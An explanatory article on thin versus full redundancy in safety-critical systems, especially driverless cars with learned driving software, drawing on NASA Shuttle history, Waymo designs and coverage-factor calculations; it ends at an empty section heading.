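# Thin versus Full Redundancy in Safety-Critical AI

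## Why safety-critical systems carry backups, and what AI changes

Redundancy means giving a system more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives when a part fails. It is most common in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. These include airliners, spacecraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and, more recently, self-driving cars. A backup may duplicate the original, like a second hydraulic line in an aircraft, or be a cruder substitute, like the narrow spare wheel that gets a car slowly to a garage. *HR-31*, a page on failure tolerance in NASA's software handbook, calls the level and type of redundancy an often controversial part of system design. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, has made choosing the redundancy harder.

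In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) that designers of a car built to drive without one cannot count on a human as the last layer of protection. If such a car's main computer fails at 110 kilometres an hour, when the car is covering about 30 metres every second, whatever takes over must already be on board.

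A safety report from the robotaxi company Waymo (2020) described a secondary computer that always ran in the background and was designed to bring the car to a safe stop if it detected a failure of the main one. The car also had a second braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and two independent power sources for the critical driving systems. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which the car's computing resembles two independent engines. Both normally run full workloads in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

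### How computers fail

Safety engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint, that can make a component fail. The component fails when it stops doing what it should, which may happen years after the fault appears, or never.

Random hardware faults have physical causes, such as heat, vibration, ageing, or a particle of radiation that flips a bit in memory. Each fault affects one unit at a particular moment, and engineers can estimate how often such faults occur by testing enough units. Design faults are mistakes in a specification, circuit or program. Every copy has them from the start, but they do no harm until a particular situation triggers them.

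When a car's driving computer fails, it either stops sending commands or sends wrong ones. The first failure, called loss of function, happens when the computer freezes, crashes or loses power. In the second, called erroneous function, the car might steer smoothly into a closed lane. Loss of function is much easier to detect, because a watchdog timer, a small clock that the computer must keep resetting, raises an alarm as soon as the resets stop. There is no such simple detector for wrong output, because a wrong steering command has the same format and timing as a right one.

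Wrong output is also more common than silence in the accident record. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, sorted 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine tenths of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 47 and went silent in 8. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have fixed three of the eight silent cases but only one of the 47 others, a Patriot missile battery whose rounding error grew the longer it ran. The 85 percent share of wrong output is probably somewhat high for software in general, because every incident in the set ended in harm, lost service or a close call, and a crash that a spare computer absorbed would rarely have been recorded. Still, a system designed to handle only silent failures would be unprepared for most of the recorded incidents.

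Fox News reported a software recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles after robotaxis drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The computers were running, but the driving system handled changing road conditions badly, so a second computer monitoring the first for hardware faults had none to detect.

### Copies, votes and spares

The simplest form of redundancy is replication, which means installing two of the same thing. Suppose a computer fails with probability *p* in a given hour. If two such computers fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability *p*². If *p* is one in ten thousand, *p*² is one in a hundred million, so adding a second computer makes total failure ten thousand times less likely.

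That calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. Two identical computers with separate power supplies come close to independence for random hardware faults. The calculation is worthless for design faults, because identical programs with identical inputs make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or misleads both the backup and the primary system, which does the job in normal operation. NASA considers common-cause software failure the most insidious failure mode in a typical spacecraft, because the usual schemes for managing redundant computers isolate the faulty device, and here no single device is at fault.

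Comparing the answers of two channels can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three channels, a voter can take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three channels fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or roughly 3*p*². With the figures above, that is three in a hundred million. This is higher than the probability for the pair, but that calculation assumed that a failed computer always signals its failure. The third channel is useful when computers give wrong answers instead of stopping. Voting does not help when all the channels encounter something their programmers did not foresee. In 2008 all four computers of a Space Shuttle failed or disagreed during fuelling for STS-124, which Prokop attributes to unexpected sensor input and missing code.

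A backup can also be a standby, which takes control only when the main system fails. A cold standby stays switched off until needed, which saves power and wear but delays the takeover. If it needs 20 seconds to start, the car in the example travels 600 metres with nobody driving. A hot standby runs continuously on live data and can take control within a fraction of a second. Waymo's secondary computer of 2020 was a hot standby, and it is hard to see how a cold one could work at motorway speed.

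The remedy for shared design faults is a backup that does the job in a different way, which is called diversity or dissimilar redundancy. NASA gives the example of the Russian Soyuz capsule, which can make a ballistic re-entry if its main attitude control system fails. In a ballistic re-entry the capsule falls without steering towards a chosen landing site, which is rougher on the crew and far less accurate. In 2003 an undefined value in the software triggered this mode on the flight Soyuz TMA-1, and the capsule still landed, though 400 kilometres short.

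Diverse backups also add little protection unless they are kept separate. In one example from NASA's handbook, unlike backups have power cables that all run through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. In a software example from the same handbook, an astronaut switches to manual control, but the manual controls may depend on part of the program that is misbehaving.

### After the fault

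Engineers inconsistently use the terms for how a car responds to a fault. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found many papers that used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them, and others whose definitions conflicted. They proposed a scheme based on whether the system still provides its specified function without posing unreasonable risk and, if so, whether its performance reaches the nominal level, which is the level expected of the same system without a fault.

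| Term | Specified function | Performance | The car after its main computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Continues | Nominal or better | Drives on to the destination as before |
| Fail-degraded | Continues | Below nominal, but safe | Drives on, more slowly |
| Fail-safe | Ceases | None | Comes to rest in a defined, safe condition |
| Fail-unsafe | Safe state lost | Irrelevant | Rolls on without adequate control |

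Their example of electronic steering shows that a component and the system containing it can have different labels. Two motors turn the steering rack, and motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque. If motor B can supply all the force the car requires, the steering system is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the system is fail-degraded. Motor A itself is fail-safe in both cases. The labels also depend on which faults occur together. A car may be fail-operational when one computer fails but fail-unsafe when a computer and a brake circuit fail together, and a single combination that the design does not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole vehicle.

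Several papers in the review call a system "fail-operational" if, after a fault, it keeps only a core function running until it reaches a defined state, such as a stopped car. Others reserve the term for a system that continues to work normally. Someone reading a manufacturer's description therefore can't tell from the term alone whether the car would finish its trip or abandon it. The industry has a more exact term for the stopped state, the "minimal risk condition", which an automated vehicle brings itself to when it cannot or should not complete a trip.

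Backups also differ in how carefully engineers have to build them. Safety standards assign each component an integrity level, a grade for the rigour of its development. Cars use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, the strictest, while civil aviation uses Development Assurance Levels, from DAL E up to DAL A. Alongside the grade, there is a target failure rate per hour of operation, which suits random faults because engineers can count them. Design mistakes have no measurable failure rate, so the grade instead governs how engineers specify, review and test the component. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the main aviation guidance, a primary system built to DAL A may have a backup built only to DAL C, provided the designers can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

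### What machine learning changes

These methods were developed for hardware and hand-written programs. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) name two ways in which learned components differ. Data determine their behaviour more than instructions do, and the learning process is fundamentally statistical, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic. A reviewer can check the line of code that applies the brakes against its requirement, but no line in a neural network defines what a pedestrian looks like, because the network is made up of very many numerical weights adjusted during training.

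AI first weakens replication, the use of identical copies as backups. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) showed a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They then saw no point in testing two identical networks side by side, because they expected them to disagree only when there were random hardware errors, such as flipped bits. Comparing a neural network with its copy can therefore catch errors in how the computer carried out the calculation, but not mistakes the network itself makes, such as taking a closed lane for an open one, because the copy makes them too.

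Doran and Reif also paired networks that differed in their internal precision, tested them on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, and accepted an answer only when both networks agreed. In one pair, the networks made 42 and 49 errors separately. They agreed on a wrong digit 21 times and disagreed on 46 other images. Pairing different networks therefore removed about half the errors but left those 46 images without an answer. The experiment is small, and digit recognition is very different from traffic, but the result suggests that different networks can have correlated errors.

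The reliability calculation is also harder to apply to learned components, because a regulator cannot use *p*² without a credible value for *p*. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of these components, and no agreed way to demonstrate that one has reached a given level of assurance. They mention one group that claimed to have derived failure rates for an aviation application but withheld the method from wider scrutiny.

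In the simplest primary-backup arrangement, the primary detects its own failure, suspends itself and alerts the backup. Fenn and colleagues saw limited evidence that learned functions, such as those that interpret camera images, can do this. Doran and Reif observe that most neural-network classifiers have no output for "don't know" and return the best match among the categories they learned, however poor it is. When Doran and Reif treated a narrow gap between the best and second-best matches as a sign of uncertainty, false answers fell only marginally while the number of uncertain ones rose.

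Conventional software also has undetected failures, as the aerospace record shows, but machine learning removes some of the usual defences against them. Detecting errors then falls to a separate monitor, which checks the primary from outside. Fenn and colleagues suggest that the usual allocation of rigour could then be reversed, with the learned primary at DAL C and the backup at DAL A. Runtime assurance builds on the same idea, using a trusted monitor, switch and backup to keep a less trusted primary within bounds.

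A backup that has to meet the strictest grade should be something engineers can specify and check, which limits how much it can do. Fenn and colleagues describe two options, a backup functionally equivalent to the primary or one with a "limp home" capability, and say the choice depends partly on how often the backup will have to operate. In the driverless car, full redundancy means a backup that can finish the trip. It must read traffic lights, predict cyclists and find its way through roadworks as well as the primary does. At present that almost certainly requires a second learned system, which would be as hard to prove safe as the first. A backup that only stops the car is thin redundancy. It may be simple enough to verify by established methods, but it leaves the passengers wherever the car comes to rest, which may be a live motorway lane if the car was travelling at 110 kilometres an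 hour.

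## What makes a backup full or partial

A backup that can only stop a car is thinner than one that can finish the trip, and many backups fall between the two. To classify a backup, an engineer can list everything the primary system does and the situations in which it does it, then work out how much of the list the backup can handle alone.

The list covers the primary's operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for. Waymo defines its own domain by geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. A domain can be as small as one fixed route along slow streets, in mild weather and daylight. A backup that could drive only that route would be full redundancy for a shuttle bus that never leaves it, but thin redundancy for a robotaxi that serves a whole city.

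The table shows the comparison for a hypothetical robotaxi whose backup can stay in a lane and stop but cannot interpret traffic lights or roadworks.

| Function | City street by day | City street at night | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Both | Both | Both |
| Follow the lane | Both | Both | Both |
| Pull over to the side | Both | Both | Primary only |
| Obey traffic lights | Primary only | Primary only | Does not arise |
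| Drive through roadworks | Primary only | Primary only | Primary only |

A backup is full if it can handle, by itself, every combination that the primary can handle. It is thin if it can handle only some of them. The backup here is thin because it handles eight of the primary's 14 combinations. That fraction does not measure safety, because the car meets some combinations every minute and others once a month.

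"By itself" means using only the sensors, power and processors that the backup still has after the failure. Even an exact copy of the primary's software is therefore a thin backup if it has to run on a computer that is too slow, or without the camera that reads traffic lights.

Whether a backup is full or thin depends on what it can do, even if its operator lets it do less. After the primary fails, even a full backup has no further backup, so the operator may prefer to end the trip early. For example, a twin-engined airliner can fly for a long time on one engine, but its pilots normally divert to a suitable airport when the other fails. Likewise, a car that pulls over after a fault may have either a full or a thin backup, and an observer could not tell which from the stop alone.

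### Other names for the distinction

"Thin" and "full" are not standard terms. Fenn and colleagues contrast "functional equivalence" with a "limp home" or "gracefully degraded" capability. *Redundant Hardware System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chi, Andrade and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo patent application whose original version dates from 2018, uses the terms "complete" and "partial" redundancy. *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, by NASA engineers Humphrey and Price, describes the Space Shuttle's backup as a "reduced-capability" system. Many companies prefer "fallback", which doesn't indicate how much the backup can do.

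The label "fully redundant" can be misleading. Waymo's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016) introduced the car's second computer under the heading of "fully redundant systems" for critical driving functions, but that computer's "sole responsibility" was to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull over or stop. This made it a thin backup, and "fully" presumably meant that the car carried a complete second computer.

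### Ways of being partial

A backup is partial if it has fewer functions than the primary, works in fewer situations, runs for less time, senses less or performs worse. Waymo's second computer of 2016 had fewer functions, since it could not drive on to the destination. It could still avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection, so this thin backup must have had some information about the road. The separate collision-avoidance systems on Waymo's cars do less. They scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the primary does not respond to something in the car's path.

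Some backups can do most of the primary system's job in certain situations but little of it in others. For example, the Shuttle's backup software could fly the vehicle during ascent and entry but had few uses in orbit.

Other backups have a time limit. The first version of the Shuttle's backup only had to keep the vehicle steady long enough for the crew to bail out, according to Chevers in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. Electrical power can also set the limit. In one design that Chi and colleagues describe, each half of the car has its own backup battery, which can supply that half after a fault. If nothing recharges the battery, the backup can run only until the battery is empty, however capable its software is.

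PlusAI's *Our Software Architecture* describes a self-driving truck whose backup is partial in both sensing and function. The truck hauls paid freight in Texas with a safety driver on board. Its primary system uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The fallback computer uses cameras and radar, and if it detects a fault in the primary, it carries out only the manoeuvres needed to stop the truck.

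Shortfalls in performance are harder to see on a list of functions. Fenn and colleagues reason that if a company introduces AI to do something better than conventional software could, a conventional backup will probably only approximate the AI's output, in its values, its timing, or both. For example, a backup that follows the same lane as the primary but reacts later and has to leave a larger gap performs the same function less well.

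Chi and colleagues describe a car that has fewer driving options as it loses sensing. Its six radar units form two groups, each with its own computer. Each group includes both forward-facing units and two of the other four. With either group alone, the car might stay on the freeway in a slower lane or switch to surface streets with less traffic. With only the forward-facing units, it might turn on its hazard lights and choose a nearby drop-off point instead of the planned destination.

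A car with four of its six radars working can still take its passenger to the right address, but its backup is thin because it can no longer use the faster lane. Finishing the trip is a good rough test of full redundancy, but a thin backup can pass it by taking an easier route.

### Full steering, thin driving

One car can have full redundancy in some parts and thin redundancy in others. In the car that Waymo described in 2020, either steering motor could steer the car alone, and either of the two inertial measurement systems could track its motion alone. The main computer could in principle have kept driving after one steering motor failed. The backup computer could only bring the car to a safe stop, even if the steering and brakes still worked, so the car had full redundancy for steering but thin redundancy for driving as a whole.

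A claim of full redundancy therefore has to specify which function is backed up and which failure the backup covers. A vehicle with "redundant steering" may still be unable to steer if the computer that commands the steering fails.

Chi and colleagues explain why a manufacturer might accept this mixture. Duplicating every component may be possible, but it may not be practical when space for sensors is limited and cost matters. They propose starting with the minimum the car must do after a failure and duplicating what that requires. Brakes and steering count as "fallback critical", so the car may have two of each or power them from both halves of its electrical system. The horn, cabin lights and air conditioning don't need a backup. Sensors used only for normal driving can go on whichever half has spare power or easier wiring.

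In one version of the design, both halves normally share one electrical circuit. An electronic fuse joins them and opens when it detects an abnormal current, voltage or temperature, which keeps a major electrical fault from spreading. The backup then has only the sensors and computers on the side that still works, so how designers divide them between the two sides helps determine whether the backup is full or thin.

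### Waymo's two engines

Waymo's computing system, which the company compared to two engines in August 2026, is harder to classify. Satish Jeyachandran, the company's vice president of engineering, and Daniel Rosenband, its compute lead, write that the two halves "normally operate as one unit running full parallel workloads" and that if one has a fault, "the other seamlessly takes over".

If a driving computer has two halves, each half could perform the whole driving task, so that if one failed, the other would lose nothing. The halves could also divide one large task between them, in which case a fault in one would remove half of the processing power that the task had been using.

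Suppose the two halves are equal and normal driving uses a fraction *u* of their combined capacity. One half can carry the whole load only if *u* is 0.5 or less. If *u* is 0.8, one half can carry 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63 percent, of the normal work. The software must then either drop the rest, perhaps by ignoring some cameras or running smaller neural networks, or take 1.6 times as long over each step. A decision that normally took 100 milliseconds would then take 160, and a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels almost two metres in the extra 60 milliseconds.

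Duplicating a system without any loss of capability is expensive because the company must leave half of its computing capacity idle or use it to repeat work already done. Waymo has increased the raw computing power in its cars twentyfold in eight years, and Jeyachandran and Rosenband expect demand to keep growing. Engineers who want to run larger models will be tempted to use the reserve capacity.

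The patent application, which also names Rosenband as an inventor, includes a design in which one computer normally handles perception, or working out what is around the car, and the other handles planning. Only the perception computer has graphics processors in this example. If either computer fails, the other has to control the car. Chi and colleagues suggest reserving some computing power for this and stopping some normal operations, such as processing images from the high-resolution forward cameras. The remaining computer would be a thin backup, though it might do far more than stop the car.

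The patent application is only weak evidence about Waymo's present cars, because patent applications cover many alternatives, some of which nobody builds, and this one also allows for two computers of equal performance. It does show that Waymo engineers had considered two cooperating computers, either of which could run alone in a reduced mode, well before the company described its computing as a pair of engines.

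Jeyachandran and Rosenband do not give the facts needed to tell whether the backup is full or partial. They give no figure for the share of computing capacity that normal driving uses, and do not specify which sensors and models the remaining half retains or how far it may drive. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a technical talk by the company, describes one of the chips in detail, including its area, memory bandwidth and power consumption of under 75 watts, but it also does not cover what one half can do alone. The phrase "seamlessly takes over" describes the handover, and a computer could take over smoothly but still be able only to pull over.

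Waymo may also have two different backup arrangements on the road. In June 2026, its technology page still described a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop. That page covers Jaguar I-PACE cars with 29 cameras, while the August post describes a newer system with 13 high-resolution cameras, so they probably describe different generations of vehicle. Based on the published evidence, the older car has a thin computing backup, and the extent of the newer car's backup is unknown.

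### Equal ability and equal weakness

By the definition above, whether a backup is full depends on what it can do, regardless of which faults it would survive. Two copies of one neural network, each with its own processor and a complete set of sensors, are full redundancy even though they share every mistake the network has learned. A small, separately written program that can only brake is a thin backup, but it may still work when a design fault has misled both copies. Being thin does not make a backup independent, however. If the braking program gets its information about the road from the primary's network, it will also miss any obstacle that the network misses.

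### The Space Shuttle's backup

NASA had to consider both the ability and the independence of backups in the Space Shuttle. During ascent and entry, four identical computers ran the same primary software to protect the vehicle against a series of hardware failures. A fifth computer handled functions that the crew could do without. NASA initially included no other backup. Its *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that the mission was "not amenable to degraded backup system mechanizations". A spacecraft halfway to orbit can't stop as a car can, so it has to reach orbit or fly back.

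A panel of experts who reviewed plans for the Shuttle's early landing tests thought it an unnecessary risk to rely on four computers running the same software. An error in that software could disable all four and leave the crew with no way to control the vehicle. According to Chevers, the panel was concerned that the scheme for keeping the computers in step was complex and that the crew had no direct manual control. Apollo had carried an analogue control system alongside its digital computer, and its astronauts could also bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly.

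Testing could not rule out such an error. The primary software for the first orbital flight filled more than 400,000 words of computer memory (a word was the unit in which the computer stored instructions and data). Humphrey and Price estimated that running every combination of its decision points would take more than 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the time.

NASA considered three options. It could build more redundancy into the primary software, commission a complete second version from an isolated team, or have a partly isolated team write a smaller program. NASA passed over the first because the primary's designers already seemed to be taking every practical measure. It rejected the complete second version, which would have been full redundancy, because it was too costly and full of functions that a backup did not need. NASA chose the smaller program, which a different contractor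 wrote at a different site.

The Shuttle's Backup Flight System ran on the fifth computer. It supported only ascent and entry, and according to NASA's *Data Processing*, it generally included just the simplest mode of each function. In orbit it could stabilise the vehicle to a limited extent, and the crew was then meant to reload the primary software and return to it. The backup could not take control automatically; an astronaut had to press a thumb switch on one of the hand controllers.

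The Shuttle's backup flight software was a thin backup for the mission as a whole, but close to a full one during ascent and entry. It had to navigate, guide and control the Shuttle until it was in a safe orbit or on the ground. This took much more software than NASA had first planned. For the landing tests, the program was about 12,000 words long, with roughly half for flight control. For orbital flights it grew to almost 100,000 words, partly because some emergency plans took the Shuttle once around the Earth before re-entry.

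Memory limited how much the backup could grow. Each computer had room for only slightly more than 100,000 words, and Humphrey and Price explain that the backup had to fit into one computer in a single load. The primary software was too large for that, so the crew loaded parts of it from tape during the flight. In this case, having fewer functions made the backup more independent, because all of it was in memory before launch and it could keep working if the tape units failed.

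The Shuttle also shows that a thin backup can have functions the primary lacks. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) notes that the backup software performed systems management during ascent and entry, when the primary software did not. In terms of the earlier definition, the backup was still thin because *B* lacked much of *P*, even though *B* also contained something outside *P*.

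The backup was only partly independent. All five computers were the same model, so they shared any flaw in the hardware design. The backup also received sensor data through the primary's computers and had to stay synchronised with them. To guard against bad data, it compared the data from several primary computers and rejected unreasonable values. A few hours before the first orbital launch, the backup failed to synchronise because of a timing error in the primary. Later analysis showed that the backup could have corrected for the error after taking control, but nobody knew that on launch day.

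The backup's testers reused material from the primary's tests to save money. Chevers recalls one case in which the two programs' outputs agreed closely and were both wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but the testers decided to do more of their own analysis because of it.

NASA intended to retire the backup after the first test flights. It kept the backup because reports of errors in the primary software declined gradually instead of stopping, and because engineers kept modifying that software. When Chevers wrote, no crew had engaged the backup in flight, so the evidence for what it could do came from simulations. These included 37 final tests under extreme conditions, which engineers added after realising that a backup would probably take over a vehicle already in serious trouble. Few of the earlier tests had started from such a state.

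### A monitor that can only veto

Some safety arrangements contain a second system that can reject the primary's output but cannot replace it. Fenn and colleagues describe a standard aviation pattern in which a monitor disconnects the primary's output or marks it as invalid. Without the primary, the monitor controls nothing, so *B* in the definition is empty and the monitor is not a backup, full or thin.

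This pattern assumes that losing the function is less serious than getting a wrong answer. That may be true of an advisory display in a cockpit, where a blank screen is often safer than a false altitude. But if a monitor only blocks a dangerous steering command while a car is on a bend, the car still needs a safe one within a fraction of a second.

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer on board the car that verifies the trajectories the company's learned driving model produces. When a check of this kind rejects a trajectory, the driving model could generate another candidate, but that would be a second attempt by the primary system. The car could also continue on the last trajectory that passed the check, which would work only briefly before going out of date. Or a separate program could plot a path to the roadside. Of these options,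 only the separate program is a backup, and whether it is full or thin depends on what it can do, regardless of how sophisticated the check is.

Waymo's collision-avoidance systems are thin backups with one function, which is to slow or stop the car when the primary system does not. Their braking replaces one command with another, so it is not a veto, though it may look like one to a passenger.

Two systems can also divide a job without either backing up the other. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations, and a lookup table (a stored set of precomputed answers) takes over where developers know the networks perform poorly. Only one of the two is responsible for the answer at any moment. If the networks fail and the design confines the table to its own situations, the drone loses collision avoidance in all the others,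 even though it had two working methods before the failure.

### Equivalent or "limp home"

Fenn and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing between an equivalent backup and a degraded one, but they stress how often the backup has to take over. The effect of that frequency is easiest to see with numbers.

Whether a limp-home backup is acceptable may depend on how much it has to drive. In a fleet that drives a million hours, if the primary fails once every 10,000 hours and the backup then needs ten minutes to get the car off the road, the backup drives for about 17 hours in total. If a sensitive monitor instead switches to the backup once an hour, for one minute each time, the backup drives for about 16,700 hours, or 1.7 percent of the total. If the backup has ten times as many accidents per hour as the primary, it raises the fleet's accident rate by about 0.015 percent in the first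 case and by 15 percent in the second.

False alarms count as much as real failures in this calculation, because the backup takes over either way. A more sensitive monitor may catch more of the primary's mistakes, but it also means the weaker backup spends more time driving. Designers therefore cannot decide how good the backup must be without knowing how the monitor will behave.

With machine learning, the backup may also do some routine work. Fenn and colleagues give the example of a camera-based system trained in high visibility, with a separate sensor that detects poor light. If the primary is unreliable in the dark and the switch selects the backup whenever light fades, the backup drives every night. It is then the regular system for part of the service, and passengers would reasonably expect it to do more than finish the trip with reduced capability.

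The operator could avoid this by stopping the service at dusk, which would remove night driving from the primary's operational design domain and so shrink *P*. The same backup would then cover a larger share of what remained. This is a legitimate way to close the gap, but it means a manufacturer can truthfully report fuller redundancy after making its car less useful.

Requiring the backup to be equivalent to the primary creates a different problem. If conventional software can match the learned primary in every situation, Fenn and colleagues consider it fair to ask why the system needs AI at all. In the drone example, the networks' advantage is that they use much less memory and power than the lookup table, which is useful but doesn't make the system safer. Fenn and colleagues conclude that, at a higher level, this arrangement amounts to a single channel. The networks and the table must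 each meet all of the safety requirements, so engineers can't develop the networks to a lower standard because the table is there.

No conventional program can serve as a full backup for most driving. Companies turned to learned systems because hand-written rules coped poorly with the variety of situations on the road, and a conventional program that could now do the whole job would be a strong candidate to replace the primary system. A full, conventional backup is therefore most likely in narrow tasks such as the drone's, where engineers can compute the right answers in advance and the difficulty is storing them.

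## How much risk a partial backup removes

A full backup for ordinary driving would probably have to be a second learned system, so many designers will settle for a partial one. How much safety they give up depends on how often the car needs an ability the backup lacks, and on whether the monitor detects the failure and the switch transfers control in time.

Suppose the primary fails *q* times per hour on average. For the backup to help, the monitor has to notice the failure in time, which it does with probability *d*, the detection coverage. The switch has to pass control to the backup (probability *s*), and the backup has to be in working order at that moment (probability *b*). The failure also has to be one that the backup can handle (probability *k*, the capability coverage). The chance that all of this succeeds is *d* × *s* × *b* × *k*, which leaves a remaining failure rate of

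*q* × (1 − *d·s·b·k*)

For a full backup *k* is 1, unless the backup shares some of the primary's mistakes.

The primary has a failure rate per hour because it runs all the time, while the other four quantities are probabilities per takeover because the backup takes over only occasionally. A backup that fails in one takeover out of a thousand is very different from one that fails once every thousand hours. Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010) model these two kinds of failure separately in *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*.

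The table uses illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any vehicle. The primary fails once every 10,000 hours, so *q* is 0.0001 per hour. Both *s* and *b* are 0.999.

| Backup | *d* | *k* | Remaining failures per hour | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Full | 0.99 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 |
| Partial | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Full, with a weaker monitor | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
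| Partial, with a weaker monitor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 |

With the better monitor, the partial backup removes 89 percent of failures and the full one almost 99 percent, so the partial backup leaves about nine times as many failures. The full backup loses nearly all of this advantage if its monitor catches only 90 percent of failures, because it cannot help with failures the monitor misses.

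When all four probabilities are close to 1, their shortfalls roughly add up. For the full backup with the better monitor, the shortfalls are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001, or 0.012 in total, and the partial backup adds another 0.1. The largest shortfall therefore accounts for most of the total. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts failures from 11 to about 2 per million hours, but raising it from 0.99 to 1 prevents only one more. With the partial backup, improving the monitor from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents less than one failure per million hours.

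Detection may well be the largest shortfall in a car with a learned driver, since a wrong steering command looks much like a right one and a neural network is poor at flagging its own mistakes. If the monitor catches only 90 percent of failures, a backup with a *k* of 0.99 leaves 11 failures per million hours and a full one leaves 10. The company would do better to spend money on improving the monitor than on adding the last few abilities to the backup.

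Engineers can get the wrong answer if they measure the probabilities separately and then multiply them. Suppose the primary fails 100 times, the monitor detects 90 of the failures, and the backup could handle 90 of the 100. If the ten failures the monitor misses are the same ten the backup can't handle, the system recovers from 90. If they are ten different failures, it recovers from only 80. Multiplying gives 81. For the formula to be exact, each probability has to be measured among the failures that got through the earlier steps, so *k* should be the share of detected failures that the backup can handle.

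### Failures that the monitor causes

The formula counts only failures of the primary, but a monitor can also cause trouble by switching away from a working primary. Güdemann and Ortmeier analysed a small system in which a primary unit reads two sensors and a backup unit reads only one of them. A monitor switches to the backup when the primary produces no output. They used a program that checks every possible sequence of events to look for the smallest combinations of failures that would leave the system without output.

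They found eight combinations of two failures. Four pair a failure of the primary with a failure of the monitor, the activation mechanism, the backup, or the one sensor that the backup reads. A fifth is the loss of both sensors. In the other three, the primary is healthy, but the monitor needlessly switches to a backup that cannot produce output.

These needless switches can matter as much as a gap in the backup's abilities. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours and the backup is out of order in one of every thousand takeovers, the system loses its function ten times in a million hours. These failures are in addition to the ones the table shows for the partial backup, and almost as numerous. The calculation assumes that the primary can't take back control. A partial backup may fail more often than this, because a false alarm can switch control to it in a situation it can't handle.

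### The coverage factor

Reliability engineers have used a factor like *d·s·b·k* since 1969, when W. G. Bouricius, W. C. Carter and P. R. Schneider of IBM described it in *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems*. They studied computers that replace their own broken parts with spares. Earlier calculations had tended to assume that a spare always took over successfully. The three introduced a "coverage" factor, usually written *c*, for the probability that the system recovers after a fault occurs.

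Coverage limits what extra spares can achieve. If *c* is 0.988, as for the full backup with the better monitor, 1.2 percent of the primary's failures bring the system down at once, whether it has one spare or ten. With *q* at 0.0001 per hour, no number of spares can bring the failure rate below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Dugan and Trivedi (1989) later modeled coverage for permanent, intermittent and transient errors in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, including events that interfere with a recovery. They also studied how sensitive a system's reliability is to its coverage. In a computer with identical spares, a spare can do whatever the broken part did, so *c* depends on detection, switching and the condition of the spare. With a partial backup, *c* must also include capability coverage, which is whether the backup can do what the broken part did.

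### Counting failures instead of hours

The easiest way to describe a partial backup is by the share of ordinary driving it can do. A company whose backup can handle 99 percent of the hours its cars spend on the road might conclude that *k* is 0.99, which would be correct if the primary were equally likely to fail at any moment. Random hardware faults come fairly close to this, since a memory chip can fail on an empty road as easily as at a busy junction.

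A learned driver's mistakes are different because they tend to cluster in situations that were rare or missing in its training. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours and the backup can handle 990,000 of them. The other 10,000 involve roadworks, police directing traffic and similar scenes. If 50 of the primary's 100 failures happen in those hours, the backup can handle only the other 50, so *k* is 0.5.

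With the better monitor, the remaining failure rate is then about 51 per million hours. A company that used 0.99 for *k* would have predicted about two. The backup has the same abilities in both calculations, so the difference comes only from where the primary fails. The robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones are an example of failures clustering in one kind of situation, and a backup that could follow lanes but not interpret roadworks would have been weak there too.

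The thesis *Computer systems* describes how to calculate the coverage factor from how often each type of error occurs and allow for faults in the recovery hardware. A list of the error types a backup can handle is therefore not enough to determine its coverage. If a backup handles nine types out of ten but the tenth causes half of all failures, its capability coverage is at most 0.5.

Measuring *k* is hard because a good primary seldom fails. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a test fleet has to drive 200,000 hours to collect 20 failures. Suppose engineers replay those 20 situations to the backup and it handles 18. The best estimate of *k* is 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. With the other values as before, there could be from about 2 to 33 remaining failures per million hours.

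Simulation can produce many more failures, but engineers then need to know how often each would occur on real roads. They also have to measure *k* again when they retrain the primary. If the new version handles roadworks but has become worse at night, the backup's capability coverage has changed even though the backup itself is the same.

### Three designs for an automated car

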